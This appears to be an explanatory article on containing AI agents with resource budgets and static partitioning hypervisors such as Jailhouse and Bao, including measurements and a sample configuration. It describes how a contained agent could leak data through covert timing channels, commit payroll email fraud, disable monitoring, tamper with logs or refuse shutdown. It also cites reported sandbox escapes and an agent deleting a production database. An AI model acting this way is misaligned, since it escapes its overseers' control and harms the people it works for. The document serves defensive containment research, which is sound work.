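# Resource isolation and fixed budgets as a way to contain AI systems

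## Resource budgets, partitions and what they are meant to contain

Resource isolation gives each program on a computer a known share of the hardware and prevents it from taking more. Engineers developed it for shared computers, and later for aircraft and cars. In AI safety, it is one proposed method of containment, which means keeping an AI system's effects within limits that hold whatever the system tries to do. The system would get a fixed share of processors, memory, devices and network capacity, and the machine would be built so that the system could use nothing beyond that share.

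The idea has become more pressing because language models now work as agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs a tool and reads the result. These actions outside the model are called tool calls, and they usually run in a sandbox. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits for every component an agent can run: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no passwords or keys unless someone grants them.

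A fixed share is appealing partly because it does not depend on the model's intentions. A cap of 48 gigabytes, if it works, limits a hostile agent as well as a helpful one.

### One machine, two programs

A company might run its payroll program and an AI agent that writes reports on the same server, which has 8 processor cores and 64 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

A resource budget is a limit on how much of a resource a system may use, in total or per period. An agent's budget might be six cores' worth of processor time, 48 GB of memory and 10 MB of data sent over the network per day. Operators can also set budgets in money or in tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads and writes.

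A partition is a set of hardware resources that belongs to only one system. With a budget of six cores' worth of time, the agent's work may run on any of the eight cores, and the payroll program may use the same core a moment later. In a partitioned machine, six particular cores and a particular 48 GB of memory belong to the agent, and the other two cores and 16 GB belong to payroll. The software that creates partitions is often a hypervisor, which runs below the operating system and divides one machine among several isolated systems. The Jailhouse and Bao hypervisors use static partitioning, in which all partitions are set when the machine is configured or started and don't change while it runs.

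A hard limit is one the system cannot exceed, or one that stops the system when it gets there, while a soft limit slows or warns it. Linux offers both for memory. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the reference document for the kernel's resource controls, explains that processes that pass their "high" mark slow down while the kernel tries to reclaim memory from them, whereas the "max" mark is a hard limit.

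Setting aside fixed amounts wastes resources when demand varies. Suppose the payroll program keeps its two cores busy on one day of a 30-day month and uses almost nothing on the others. Its peak-to-average ratio, the highest use divided by the mean, is then close to 30. Holding two cores and 16 GB for it all month, whether or not it uses them, is a reservation. To reduce the waste, an operator can use overcommitment, promising more in total than exists on the bet that not everyone will need it at once. The operator might set memory limits of 48 GB for the agent and 32 GB for payroll, a total of 80 GB on a 64 GB machine. Linux permits this for limits but not for exclusive allocations. Heo specifies that the system should reject any configuration in which exclusive allocations add up to more than there is.

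Spatial isolation keeps one partition from reading or changing another's memory and devices, and temporal isolation keeps it from slowing the other down. Temporal isolation is harder to achieve because partitions on separate cores still typically reach memory through the same controllers and often share a cache, the small fast memory near the processor. The slowdown that one partition causes in another through this shared hardware is called interference.

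Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone (2022), in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors*, point out that safety engineers and security engineers mean different things by temporal isolation. For safety, the agent's activity must not deprive payroll of the hardware it needs, while for security, the agent must not even be able to detect when payroll is using the hardware. A machine can easily meet the safety requirement and fail the security one.

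### From confinement to AI containment

The security concern dates back at least to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from opening files without permission. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner, and called this the confinement problem. A leak is harder to detect than a malfunction because it generally leaves no sign, whereas a malfunctioning program produces wrong answers.

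Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file in the owner's directory. Others use the program's resource consumption. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits but does not eliminate it. The program can also vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, while another process watches the machine speed up and slow down. That signal is noisy, but if the program has any effect on the machine's speed, error-correcting codes can carry a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson called this a covert channel, a term that now covers any way to pass information through something that was not meant to carry it.

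A budget still lets a program leak information through its resource use, because it only sets a ceiling. A program that may use anything from 0 to 48 GB can encode a message in the amount it uses. Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the program puts into such channels, and that the supervisor (the trusted software in charge of the machine) make the program's behaviour conform by slowing it down or generating spurious disk activity. In effect, outsiders would see a fixed pattern of use rather than a capped one. Lampson conceded that this might be demanding, and suggested an easier alternative of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

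In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered a different adversary, artificial general intelligence, which is a system with roughly human ability at most cognitive tasks. They thought an unsafe one might falsify its own tests, acquire more resources, hide dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices and break into computers on the internet. They called the barriers against these actions containment. They wanted containment for testing such systems and did not regard it as a long-term solution.

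They graded containment by cost. Light containment consists of measures that researchers will tolerate while they think a breakthrough is far off, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment may add cost, but within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment needs strong theoretical grounds for believing that nothing can get round it, and one of their examples limits the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers. They also note that an AI could vary its power consumption so that a graph of it carries a message, which is a new form of Lampson's load channel.

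They rated the sandboxing tools of the time poorly. Nobody had developed the tools with an AI adversary in mind, and every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. The tools also suited AI work badly, because large models run on many linked machines and on graphics processors (GPUs), whose drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. Unplugging the network cable would not be enough either, because it does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from tampering.

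The complaint about purpose is now out of date. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes Agent Sandbox, a project for the cluster-management system Kubernetes whose intended uses include running untrusted code written by language models. The complaint about vulnerabilities still largely holds. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that in September 2026 an agent got out of a sandbox at OpenAI, even though the company had improved its security after an earlier escape. Many agents run with much weaker isolation. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined a sample of agent frameworks and found that 17% had no isolation, 45% ran tools as separate processes with basic resource limits, and 31% used containers, which package a program with its own view of files and network.

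### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The agent has a fixed share of the machine" can suggest three claims. The usage claim is that the agent's consumption stays under its limits. The isolation claim is that the agent cannot disturb, read or signal to other systems, except through channels that the configuration openly provides. The harm claim is that the damage the agent can do is limited. The usage claim does not imply the isolation claim, which does not imply the harm claim.

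On the overcommitted server, an agent can disrupt payroll even when both stay within their limits. If the agent is using 40 GB of its permitted 48 on payday and payroll needs 30 GB of its permitted 32, the machine is 6 GB short, and payroll may slow to a crawl or crash.

Proper partitions would fix that shortage, but the agent could still send signals to a program on the payroll side, for instance one planted by an accomplice. The agent alternates between a second of heavy memory traffic and a second of quiet, according to the bits of a message, and the other program reads the bits by timing its own memory accesses. At one bit per second, the agent can send a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes while using only its own cores and memory. The agent can also learn when payroll is running by timing its own work. Defences exist, such as padding every time slot to a fixed length,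 but a cap on cores and gigabytes doesn't prevent these leaks.

Now suppose all of these channels are closed, so the isolation claim is true. The agent still has to deliver its reports, so the operator lets it email staff. It writes to the payroll manager in an employee's name and asks for next month's salary to go to a new bank account. The message is 200 bytes, or 0.002% of the daily network budget. The manager makes the change and the wages go to a stranger, although the agent never accessed the payroll program.

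Human fraudsters already do this. The Maryland Attorney General's *Consumer Alert* describes a payroll manager who received such an email from someone posing as an employee. In another case, the manager checked with the employee first, and the fraud failed. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists losses of $3 billion in 2025 from business email compromise, the broader category of fraud that includes these emails.

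Accidents fit the pattern too. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups. By the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in its credentials, and the deletion took nine seconds. It had found an access token in an unrelated file, and the token gave it authority over everything the company kept with its hosting provider. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the founder later confirmed the data had been recovered. Narrower permissions on the token would have made a difference, but halving the agent's memory would not.

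Budgets can still limit harm that grows with quantity. At 10 megabytes a day, copying out a one-terabyte archive takes about 274 years. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise states that rate limits reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a high-impact action.

### The auditing argument

There is a separate case for fixed allocations, which is that an outsider could check them. It runs roughly as follows:

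- The operator writes the allocation down before the system runs.
- Something outside the contained system enforces the allocation.
- A third party can compare the written record with the machine.
- Therefore a third party can establish that the system kept to its allocation, without trusting the system or understanding its reasoning.

The conclusion establishes only the usage claim. An auditor also needs evidence about the hardware that partitions still share before vouching for isolation, and needs to know what the permitted channels can do before vouching that harm is limited.

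Without an allocation written in advance, an auditor can measure usage but can't tell whether it is allowed. Forty gigabytes on payday might be a breach or might be normal. A milder problem arises when software adjusts the shares as demand changes, because the auditor then needs a full log of the changes and some reason to trust whatever made them. Cesarano and colleagues give an example of what a proper record contains. A US government security profile for separation kernels, the kind of minimal software on which partitioning hypervisors rest, requires the configuration data to set minimum and maximum quotas of memory and processing time for each partition. It also requires a limit on the capacity of covert channels, which was Lampson's alternative to blocking them, but leaves the figure to be filled in.

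The argument also fails if the agent can tamper with the enforcement, since it could raise its own limit or rewrite the log. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) report in *Airlock* that audits after recent sandbox escapes found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Their design keeps the rules and the log in a second virtual machine, isolated by hardware, so that an agent that has taken over its own operating system still cannot alter them. Ordinary containers offer weaker protection because the same kernel enforces the limits and handles every file and connection request from the agent's programs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* notes that a single vulnerability in that kernel is enough for escape.

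Enforcement also has to stop violations, as well as detect them. During the September 2026 escape at OpenAI, the agent sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the training run did not stop automatically as expected, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

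If no third party can compare the record with the machine, others have to take the operator's word that the two match. The record may list six cores while the server is configured differently. Attestation is one technical way to address this. The hardware produces evidence of the software and settings that a virtual machine started with, and a verifier checks that evidence against the expected values. Abdollahi and colleagues caution that attestation does not prove that the agent is honest or that the software remains uncompromised after startup.

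So auditors also have to run tests. Cesarano and colleagues propose filling some partitions with hostile test programs while a monitor checks whether the ordinary partitions suffer. Mathematical proof would be stronger, but they consider it too costly for most products and inapplicable above roughly 10,000 to 15,000 lines of code. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* found that high-assurance auditing remains rare among agent frameworks, even those that isolate what their agents run.

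## The Jailhouse and Bao hypervisors, which divide a machine once at start-up

Engineers adopted static partitioning to put fewer computers into their products. A car can contain dozens to a hundred control units, and a factory machine often has one computer for its critical controls and another for the operator's screen. Manufacturers want to merge such systems onto one multicore chip, as long as a crash in the screen software can't stop the machine. Siemens developed the Jailhouse hypervisor for this purpose. *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (Ramsauer, Kiszka and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated it on a drone with four cores. Two cores ran the flight controls, and the other two were free for tasks such as Wi-Fi and camera tracking. Bao, which researchers at the University of Minho in Portugal released in 2020, is aimed at the same market.

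Neither hypervisor was designed for AI agents, but both are a useful test of containment by fixed shares because they apply the idea unusually strictly. Siemens states that Jailhouse does not support any overcommitment of processors, memory or devices.

### How Jailhouse and Bao divide the machine

Jailhouse's developers call a partition a cell. Creating one takes five steps:

1. Linux boots normally and sets up the hardware. The administrator has already reserved a block of memory that Linux will not touch, to hold the hypervisor and the new cell. In the example in Texas Instruments' *Jailhouse*, a user guide for one of the company's chips, this block is 518 MB.
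2. The administrator loads Jailhouse through a module of the Linux kernel and supplies a configuration file for the whole machine. The hypervisor takes control of all the hardware and hands it back to Linux as the file prescribes. Linux keeps running, but now inside a virtual machine, the "root cell".
3. The administrator supplies a second configuration file for the new cell. Linux stops using the cores listed there, and the hypervisor moves those cores, with the listed memory and devices, from Linux to the cell.
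4. Linux copies a program or a second operating system into the cell's memory. The cell is not running yet.
5. The administrator starts the cell. The hypervisor withdraws Linux's access to the memory that Linux has just filled, and the cell's cores begin to run.

From then on, the hypervisor should ideally do nothing unless a cell breaks the rules. Each switch from a virtual machine to the hypervisor, called a VM exit, takes time. Current hardware still forces some exits, for instance to deliver interrupts, the signals that make a core pause its work to respond to a device or a timer.

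Starting from Linux keeps Jailhouse small, because Linux has drivers for a huge range of hardware and the hypervisor needs hardly any of its own. But Jailhouse can be no more trustworthy than the Linux system that loaded it. As far as Ramsauer and colleagues know, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska was the first to insert a hypervisor underneath a running operating system, and she used the technique to plant undetectable malware.

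Bao starts without Linux. The firmware and bootloader load Bao, which sets up all the partitions from a table compiled into its program file and then starts every guest. Linux can run in a partition, but it has no special privileges there. Changing the table requires rebuilding the file and restarting the machine. Jailhouse is less static, because its root cell can destroy and create cells while the machine runs.

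### What keeps a system inside its partition

Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, define these hypervisors by three properties. Each virtual CPU, the processor a guest operating system uses, has its own physical core, so the hypervisor needs no scheduler to share out processor time. The hypervisor allocates and maps all memory at build time or during start-up. It assigns each device and its interrupts directly to one virtual machine.

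The hypervisor enforces the memory boundary with a second stage of address translation. On an ordinary computer, the operating system keeps tables that translate a program's addresses into physical locations in memory. Under a hypervisor, the processor looks up the result of that translation in a second set of tables, which the guest cannot edit. If the hypervisor gives an agent 48 GB, the second set has entries for only those 48 GB. An agent that takes over its own operating system can rewrite the first set, but it still cannot reach the payroll program's memory or anything else outside its 48 GB. If it tries an address without an entry in the second set, the processor immediately switches to the hypervisor, and Jailhouse stops the cell.

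Devices need a separate check because many of them read and write memory directly, without going through a core. An agent in control of a disk could otherwise make it overwrite payroll's data. On Arm chips, a unit called the SMMU (elsewhere usually an IOMMU) applies the hypervisor's restrictions to these accesses. In *Static Hardware Partitioning on RISC-V*, Ramsauer, Huber and colleagues (2022) ported Jailhouse to RISC-V, an open processor design whose developers were still specifying its IOMMU. They found that without an IOMMU, a guest could not use devices with direct memory access unless the hypervisor intervened heavily.

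### Cache colouring

Translation tables control which memory a cell can access, but not how fast it can access it. Cells usually share the last-level cache, the one closest to main memory. This cache is divided into groups of slots called sets, and the hardware uses certain bits of each piece of data's physical address to choose its set. When two cells use data in the same set, they can push each other's data out and have to fetch it again from main memory.

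The hypervisor can't change how the hardware picks a set, but it does decide which physical pages of memory each cell receives. Some of the bits that pick the set are also part of the page number, and each pattern of those bits is a "colour". Pages of different colours never compete for the same sets. Xen's guide to the technique gives the number of colours as

colours = cache size ÷ number of ways ÷ page size,

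where the number of ways is the number of slots in each set. For a 1 MiB cache with 16 ways and pages of 4 KiB, a way is 64 KiB and there are 16 colours. Pages 0, 16, 32 and so on have the first colour, pages 1, 17 and 33 have the second, and the pattern repeats through the whole of memory. If the agent receives only pages of twelve colours and payroll only pages of the other four, neither can evict the other's data from the cache.

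Colouring has drawbacks even when no cell interferes with another. Each cell gets a smaller cache. The hypervisor also has to map memory in small pages, which need far more table lookups than 2 MiB "superpages", because each superpage contains every colour. Colours also tie the division of the cache to the division of memory, since a cell with four of the sixteen colours also holds a quarter of all physical memory. That suits the payroll program, which has 16 GB out of 64, but would not suit a system that needs a lot of cache and little memory.

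### Measurements on four hypervisors

Martins and Pinto measured the overhead of partitioning and how well it isolates virtual machines. They tested Jailhouse, Bao and two other systems that operators can configure in the same way, Xen and seL4. Xen is a general-purpose hypervisor that normally depends on a privileged Linux virtual machine, Dom0, to manage the others, but its "Dom0-less" mode boots all guests directly. seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal operating system core, with mathematical proofs of its correctness. They ran it with the CAmkES VMM, which gives each virtual machine a separate manager program with no special privileges.

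Both researchers had worked on Bao, so they had a stake in the results. But they consulted people from all four projects, repeated some experiments in response, and released their code and configurations.

The test machine was a Xilinx board with four Arm Cortex-A53 cores and a 1 MiB shared cache. Linux ran automotive and industrial benchmarks in a partition with one core. To create interference, another partition with two cores wrote continuously to a buffer the same size as the cache. The table gives the worst benchmark slowdowns, relative to the same board without a hypervisor, and the average delay before a program responds to a timer interrupt.

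| Hypervisor | Lines of code | Slowdown, quiet neighbour | Slowdown, busy neighbour | Interrupt delay, quiet neighbour | Interrupt delay, busy neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 8,400 | under 1% | about 105% | 840 ns | 7,260 ns |
| Jailhouse | 12,100 | under 1% | about 105% | 1,090 ns | 7,730 ns |
| Xen (Dom0-less) | 67,300 | under 1% | about 105% | 2,800 ns | 23,000 ns |
| seL4 with CAmkES VMM | 55,000 | up to 7% | up to 125% | 9,400 ns | 85,940 ns |

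Partitioning adds almost no overhead when other guests aren't competing for shared hardware. The exception is seL4, mainly because the CAmkES VMM did not support superpages. When Martins and Pinto turned superpages off in the other three hypervisors, most of the difference between them and seL4 disappeared.

The busy neighbour used only the cores, memory and devices in its own partition throughout the experiment, but it still more than doubled the running time of the worst-affected benchmark. Temporal isolation therefore failed badly, even though the usage claim held.

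Colouring fixed only part of this. Martins and Pinto tested it on Bao, Jailhouse and Xen, but not on seL4, for which no public version existed. With a quiet neighbour, colouring alone slowed the benchmarks by up to about 20%. In the case they describe in detail, an active neighbour added as much as 105 percentage points of slowdown without colouring and 38 points with it, which brought the total slowdown with colouring to about 58%. Colouring had returned cache misses to their level with a quiet neighbour, so the remaining interference has to come from somewhere else, such as the buses and the memory controller that all the partitions share.

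A reduction from 105 points to 38 is an improvement for an embedded engineer, but it does much less for confinement, because Lampson's covert channel needs only a detectable difference, and 38 points is easy to detect. Martins and Pinto also did not tune the neighbour to do as much damage as possible, so an agent that deliberately contends for memory might do more.

Interrupt handling slowed down more than the benchmarks did. The delay was about 200 nanoseconds without a hypervisor and 430 times that with seL4 and a busy neighbour. Part of the increase came from the hypervisors' own code and data sharing the cache with everything else. When Martins and Pinto reserved a cache colour for the hypervisor itself, Bao's delay fell almost to its level without a busy neighbour, while Xen's was still 6,300 nanoseconds. Jailhouse and Bao can also let interrupts go straight to the guest. Combined with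 colouring, this cut the delay beside the busy neighbour to 232 nanoseconds for Jailhouse and 243 for Bao. However, direct delivery severely limits the hypervisor's ability to manage devices.

This result matters for containment even though 86 microseconds is too short to affect an agent that writes reports. It shows that the partitions also share the hypervisor, and that one partition's activity can change how quickly the hypervisor serves another.

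The percentages apply to small embedded chips. Martins and Pinto found consistent results for Bao on a second Arm board, but a 64 GB server has different caches and far more memory bandwidth, so an operator would need to measure that server separately.

### A sample configuration for an AI agent

On the earlier example server with 8 cores and 64 GB, the payroll program stays in Linux, the root cell, and the agent gets six cores and 48 GB in its own cell. The agent has a disk but no network card. Its only link to the outside is a 1 MB block of memory that it shares with Linux, where a relay program passes on its emails and sends its requests to a language model running elsewhere.

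A Jailhouse configuration for this cell could look like the one below. It is based on published files such as Automotive Grade Linux's *agl linux x86 demo*, but omits interrupts, device registers and some bookkeeping, and assumes that physical memory starts at address zero and has no gaps.

```c
.cell = {
    .name  = "report-agent",
    .flags = JAILHOUSE_CELL_PASSIVE_COMMREG,
},
.cpus = { 0xfc },                     /* cores 2 to 7 */
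.mem_regions = {
    {   /* private memory: 48 GB */
        .phys_start = 0x400000000,
        .virt_start = 0x0,
        .size       = 0xc00000000,
        .flags = JAILHOUSE_MEM_LOADABLE | JAILHOUSE_MEM_DMA |
                 JAILHOUSE_MEM_READ | JAILHOUSE_MEM_WRITE |
                 JAILHOUSE_MEM_EXECUTE,
    },
    {   /* mailbox shared with Linux: 1 MB */
        .phys_start = 0x3fff00000,
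        .virt_start = 0xc00000000,
        .size       = 0x100000,
        .flags = JAILHOUSE_MEM_READ | JAILHOUSE_MEM_WRITE |
                 JAILHOUSE_MEM_ROOTSHARED,
    },
},
.pci_devices = {
    {   /* the agent's own disk */
        .type = JAILHOUSE_PCI_TYPE_DEVICE,
        .bdf  = 0x0200,
    },
},
```

An auditor can check much of this by reading the configuration, without understanding the agent or even knowing what it is for. 0xfc is 11111100 in binary, with one digit per core, so the cell has cores 2 to 7 and Linux keeps cores 0 and 1. The private memory runs from 16 GB to 64 GB. The flag ending in "DMA" lets the disk read and write that memory directly. The mailbox lacks this flag, so the disk can't reach it. Only the mailbox is open to both the cell and Linux.

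The "passive" flag in the third line may be the most important one for an AI system. According to Jailhouse's *Hypervisor Interface for Cells*, the hypervisor by default sends a cell a request before shutting it down, and the cell can reject it. A cell can also lock the configuration, which prevents the administrator from creating cells or destroying other ones. These features make sense when the cell is flying a drone and Linux is the less reliable system. When the cell contains an agent, the cell is the less reliable system, and the default would let the agent refuse its own shutdown. The "passive" flag removes the request. To set the lock, a cell writes to a special page of memory that the configuration has to grant it, and the sample does not grant that page.

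On the running machine, the auditor can list the active cells and read counters of how often each core has switched to the hypervisor and why. The hypervisor also refuses to create a cell with resources that already belong to any cell other than Linux's. But the auditor's queries pass through Linux, which also loaded the hypervisor. Martins and Pinto argue that the root cell is part of the code that every cell has to trust, which undoes much of the benefit of keeping the hypervisor to 12,000 lines. An attacker who controlled Linux could destroy the agent's cell and create a larger one.

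Bao is better in this respect. Its partition table is part of the hypervisor's program file, so a single cryptographic fingerprint covers both, and no guest has the power to change the table later. But the table contains traps, several of which the Bao Project's *Configuration File* points out:

- If the virtual machines together have more cores than the machine, a guest may fail to boot without any warning.
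- The field that names particular cores only expresses a preference. If two entries overlap, the hypervisor chooses the cores.
- Cores, memory regions and interrupts always belong to one virtual machine, but the table can assign some devices to several.
- Colouring may not take effect in a memory region with a fixed physical address, because a continuous range of addresses contains every colour.

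The conflict between colours and fixed addresses has arisen in Xen as well as Bao. The patches Nonato (2024) posted to add colouring to Xen did not work with its feature for assigning fixed memory. An auditor may therefore have to choose between knowing exactly which memory an agent has and knowing that it has its own part of the cache.

Commercial products can be stricter about start-up. QNX's *Hypervisor security* describes a hypervisor that starts a virtual machine only after verifying that its memory, cores and devices are available. After launch, the virtual machine cannot add to them, although some settings, such as which cores it runs on, can still change.

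Parts of the agent's budget cannot be set in these configurations. The operator wanted to limit the agent to 10 MB of network data per day, but Bao's entry for a shared-memory channel has fields only for its address, size and interrupts, not for a rate. The Jailhouse sample sets the size of the mailbox but not how often the agent may fill it. On their small board, Martins and Pinto moved data through shared memory at about 1,500 MiB per second, which would use up the daily allowance in about 6 milliseconds. The relay program in Linux therefore has to count the bytes, and an auditor has to examine that program separately. The payroll fraud from the previous section would still work, since a 200-byte email fits in the mailbox.

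Strict partitions also make the agent harder to watch. Once its cell is running, Linux can no longer read the agent's private memory, so a monitoring program running on Linux can read only the mailbox. The operator could mark the whole 48 GB as shared with the root cell. A monitor could then inspect the agent at any time, but anyone who controlled Linux could also tamper with it.

### Where the design fits AI agents badly

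The central assumption of static partitioning, which Ramsauer and colleagues state in their RISC-V paper, is that the machine has more computing power than the work requires. This is reasonable for a drone, because its designers know how much computation it takes to keep the drone level. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes a single architect who knows the behaviour and needs of every virtual machine. Nobody has that knowledge about an agent that chooses its own actions. It may spend an hour reading documents and then start a calculation that could use every available core.

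Virtual machines cannot borrow resources that the operator has reserved for another. Payroll's two cores stand almost idle for 29 days of the month, which wastes 58 of the machine's 240 core-days, or about 24% of its processing capacity. On payday, payroll is still limited to two cores, even if the agent has nothing to do. Mignerey and colleagues count this inability to reclaim time from idle virtual machines among the main disadvantages of static partitioning. The same restriction is also the source of static partitioning's main advantage, because the hypervisor needs no rule for deciding which virtual machine gets a core next.

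The operator could redraw the partitions before each payday. With Bao, this means restarting the whole machine, including payroll. With Jailhouse, an administrator can shut down the agent's cell, destroy it and create a smaller one while Linux keeps running, but the agent loses everything it had in memory. Xen is more flexible. Mignerey and colleagues explain that its "null" scheduler gives each virtual CPU its own core, as Bao does, but still lets administrators add, remove and move virtual machines without a reboot. Each of these changes also adds to the log an auditor has to follow.

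Static partitioning also limits the number of agents, because every partition needs at least one core. The example server can hold at most eight systems, and a company with a hundred agents would need at least a hundred cores even if most of the agents were idle. The approach is therefore more plausible for a few long-running systems considered dangerous than for large numbers of ordinary assistants.

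The third difficulty is that devices have to be assigned whole. If the server has one network card, either payroll or the agent can have it. The operator can buy another card or, as in the sample, let one side relay data for the other. GPUs raise the same problem at much greater expense, unless the hardware can divide them. Some devices are also hard to separate from each other. Martins and Pinto note that the controls for clocks, power and resets may lie so close together in memory that the translation tables can't give one cell access to its own controls without exposing another's. The hypervisor then has to intercept each access, which makes it larger and slower. On RISC-V, where registers of the interrupt controller for several cores share a page, Ramsauer and colleagues found that an access that normally takes 3 processor cycles could take up to 16,000 when the neighbouring Linux was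 busy.

Bao's developers have begun to relax the rule that each device is assigned whole to one virtual machine. Peixoto (2026), in *virt*, submitted Linux drivers that let virtual machines under Bao share a device through VirtIO, a standard interface for virtual devices. One virtual machine operates the device for the others. Sharing saves hardware, but every request the agent makes to the device goes to software in another partition. That software is an additional target for attack, and its response times may reveal how busy the other users are.

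### The state of the software in late 2026

Mignerey and colleagues examined the code of open-source embedded hypervisors as it stood on 20 October 2026. They excluded Jailhouse, partly because Bao represented the same approach and partly because Jailhouse's code had not changed since January 2023. Texas Instruments still offers Jailhouse with a much more recent Linux kernel, so it remains usable, but anyone using it to contain an AI system would have to find and fix new vulnerabilities with little help from the original project.

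The Bao project released version 2.0.0 in March 2026. Xen is also under active development, and ACRN, a hypervisor for embedded devices, has its own static mode. According to the survey, all of them still allow interference through caches and memory buses, which the operator has to limit by other means.

The seL4 project has changed since the 2023 comparison. Martins and Pinto expected a newer framework to replace CAmkES, and seL4's *Microkit Release 2.0.0* (2025) added virtual machines with several virtual CPUs, which a six-core agent would need. Martins and Pinto considered seL4 far superior for security because the verified microkernel is the only trusted code that all its virtual machines share, but at the time the proofs did not cover configurations with more than one core.

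## Memory contention between partitions, and budgets for memory traffic

Since 2019, a research group at the University of Kansas has been measuring the slowdown caused by programs tuned to do as much damage as possible, unlike Martins and Pinto's busy neighbour. On one small board, programs on three cores made a program on the fourth run 346 times slower. On current desktop and server processors, the worst slowdowns are by factors in the thousands. The interfering programs stayed on their own cores and never touched the victim's memory.

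The usual remedy is a budget for memory traffic, which limits each core to a fixed number of bytes per millisecond. Whether the budget works depends on what it counts, which in turn depends on the route a memory request takes.

### The path of a memory request

A core that needs a piece of data looks first in its own small cache. If the data isn't there, the request goes to the last-level cache, which all the cores use, and then if necessary to main memory (DRAM). Data moves between caches and memory in fixed blocks called cache lines, usually of 64 bytes. Beyond the core's own cache, a request can meet five bottlenecks:

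1. **Cache banks.** The last-level cache often consists of several banks that work in parallel. Two requests for the same bank have to queue.
2. **Miss registers.** When the last-level cache lacks the data, it notes the request in one of a small number of registers until the data arrives from memory. In the meantime it can serve other requests.
3. **The write-back buffer.** New data pushes old data out of the cache. If a program has changed the old data, the cache must copy it back to memory, but reads are more urgent, so the old data waits in a buffer.
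4. **The memory controller.** It keeps separate queues for reads and writes. The connection to memory carries data in only one direction at a time and loses time when it switches, so the controller lets writes accumulate and sends them in batches. Reads wait while a batch goes out.
5. **DRAM banks.** Main memory also consists of banks that work in parallel. Each bank is a grid of cells with one open row at a time, and moving to a different row takes roughly 45 to 65 nanoseconds.

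A partition has its own cores and, with colouring, its own slots in the last-level cache, but everything on the list normally stays shared. The miss registers and the write-back buffer are especially troublesome, because when either fills up, the cache stops accepting requests. A program then has to wait even for data already in its own part of the cache.

### Slowdowns of a hundred times and more

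Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, tested this on four small boards of the kind found in embedded products. They timed a victim program that repeatedly read data small enough to fit in the shared cache, first alone on one core and then while up to three programs on the other cores read or wrote arrays too large for the cache.

Neighbours that only read had little effect on the boards' simpler processors, but neighbours that wrote slowed the victim by up to 346 times on a Raspberry Pi 3. At that rate, a one-second task would take almost six minutes. Bechtel and Yun then divided the cache equally among the cores. The share of the victim's requests that missed the cache fell from 20.25% to 0.32%, so the partitioning worked as intended, but the slowdown was about as bad as before.

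Simulations suggested that the slowdown came from the write-back buffer. A write that misses the cache can cause two transfers, one to fetch the line and one to copy an old line back to memory, so heavy writing fills the buffer quickly. Prefetchers, circuits that fetch data before a program requests it, add to the load. The older Raspberry Pi 2 has a less aggressive prefetcher and showed no significant slowdown. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on chip details that partition tables do not record.

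Contention at the cache banks is milder and easier to isolate. Sullivan, Manley and colleagues (2024) measured it on a Raspberry Pi 4 in *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems*. They found a slowdown of up to 8.7 times when the victim and its neighbours used the same cache bank, and none when they used different banks.

Contention for a DRAM bank makes the slowdown even worse. In *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, Bechtel and Yun (2020) directed all the neighbours' cache misses to one DRAM bank, mostly to different rows, so that the cache's buffers would drain as slowly as possible. On one board, this slowed the victim by about 111 times, compared with a little over 20 times for ordinary sequential writing.

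A single bank is slow because of a limit that has barely changed in decades. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, call it the guaranteed bandwidth, meaning what memory can deliver when every request needs a different row of the same bank:

guaranteed bandwidth = 64 bytes ÷ row-cycle time.

With a row-cycle time of 60 nanoseconds, the worst-case memory bandwidth is 1.07 GB per second. The measured worst case was 1.04 GB per second on an Nvidia Jetson computer whose 256 banks have a combined peak of 204.8 GB per second. Manufacturers have made memory faster mainly by letting more banks work at once, so the gap between the peak and the worst case keeps growing.

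On a Raspberry Pi 5, neighbours writing to a single bank slowed the victim by a factor of 88 with less than 440 MB of writes per second. Of the four traffic patterns that Sullivan and colleagues tried, this one slowed the victim the most even though it used the least bandwidth, and the pattern that used the most bandwidth slowed it the least.

### How a memory-traffic budget works

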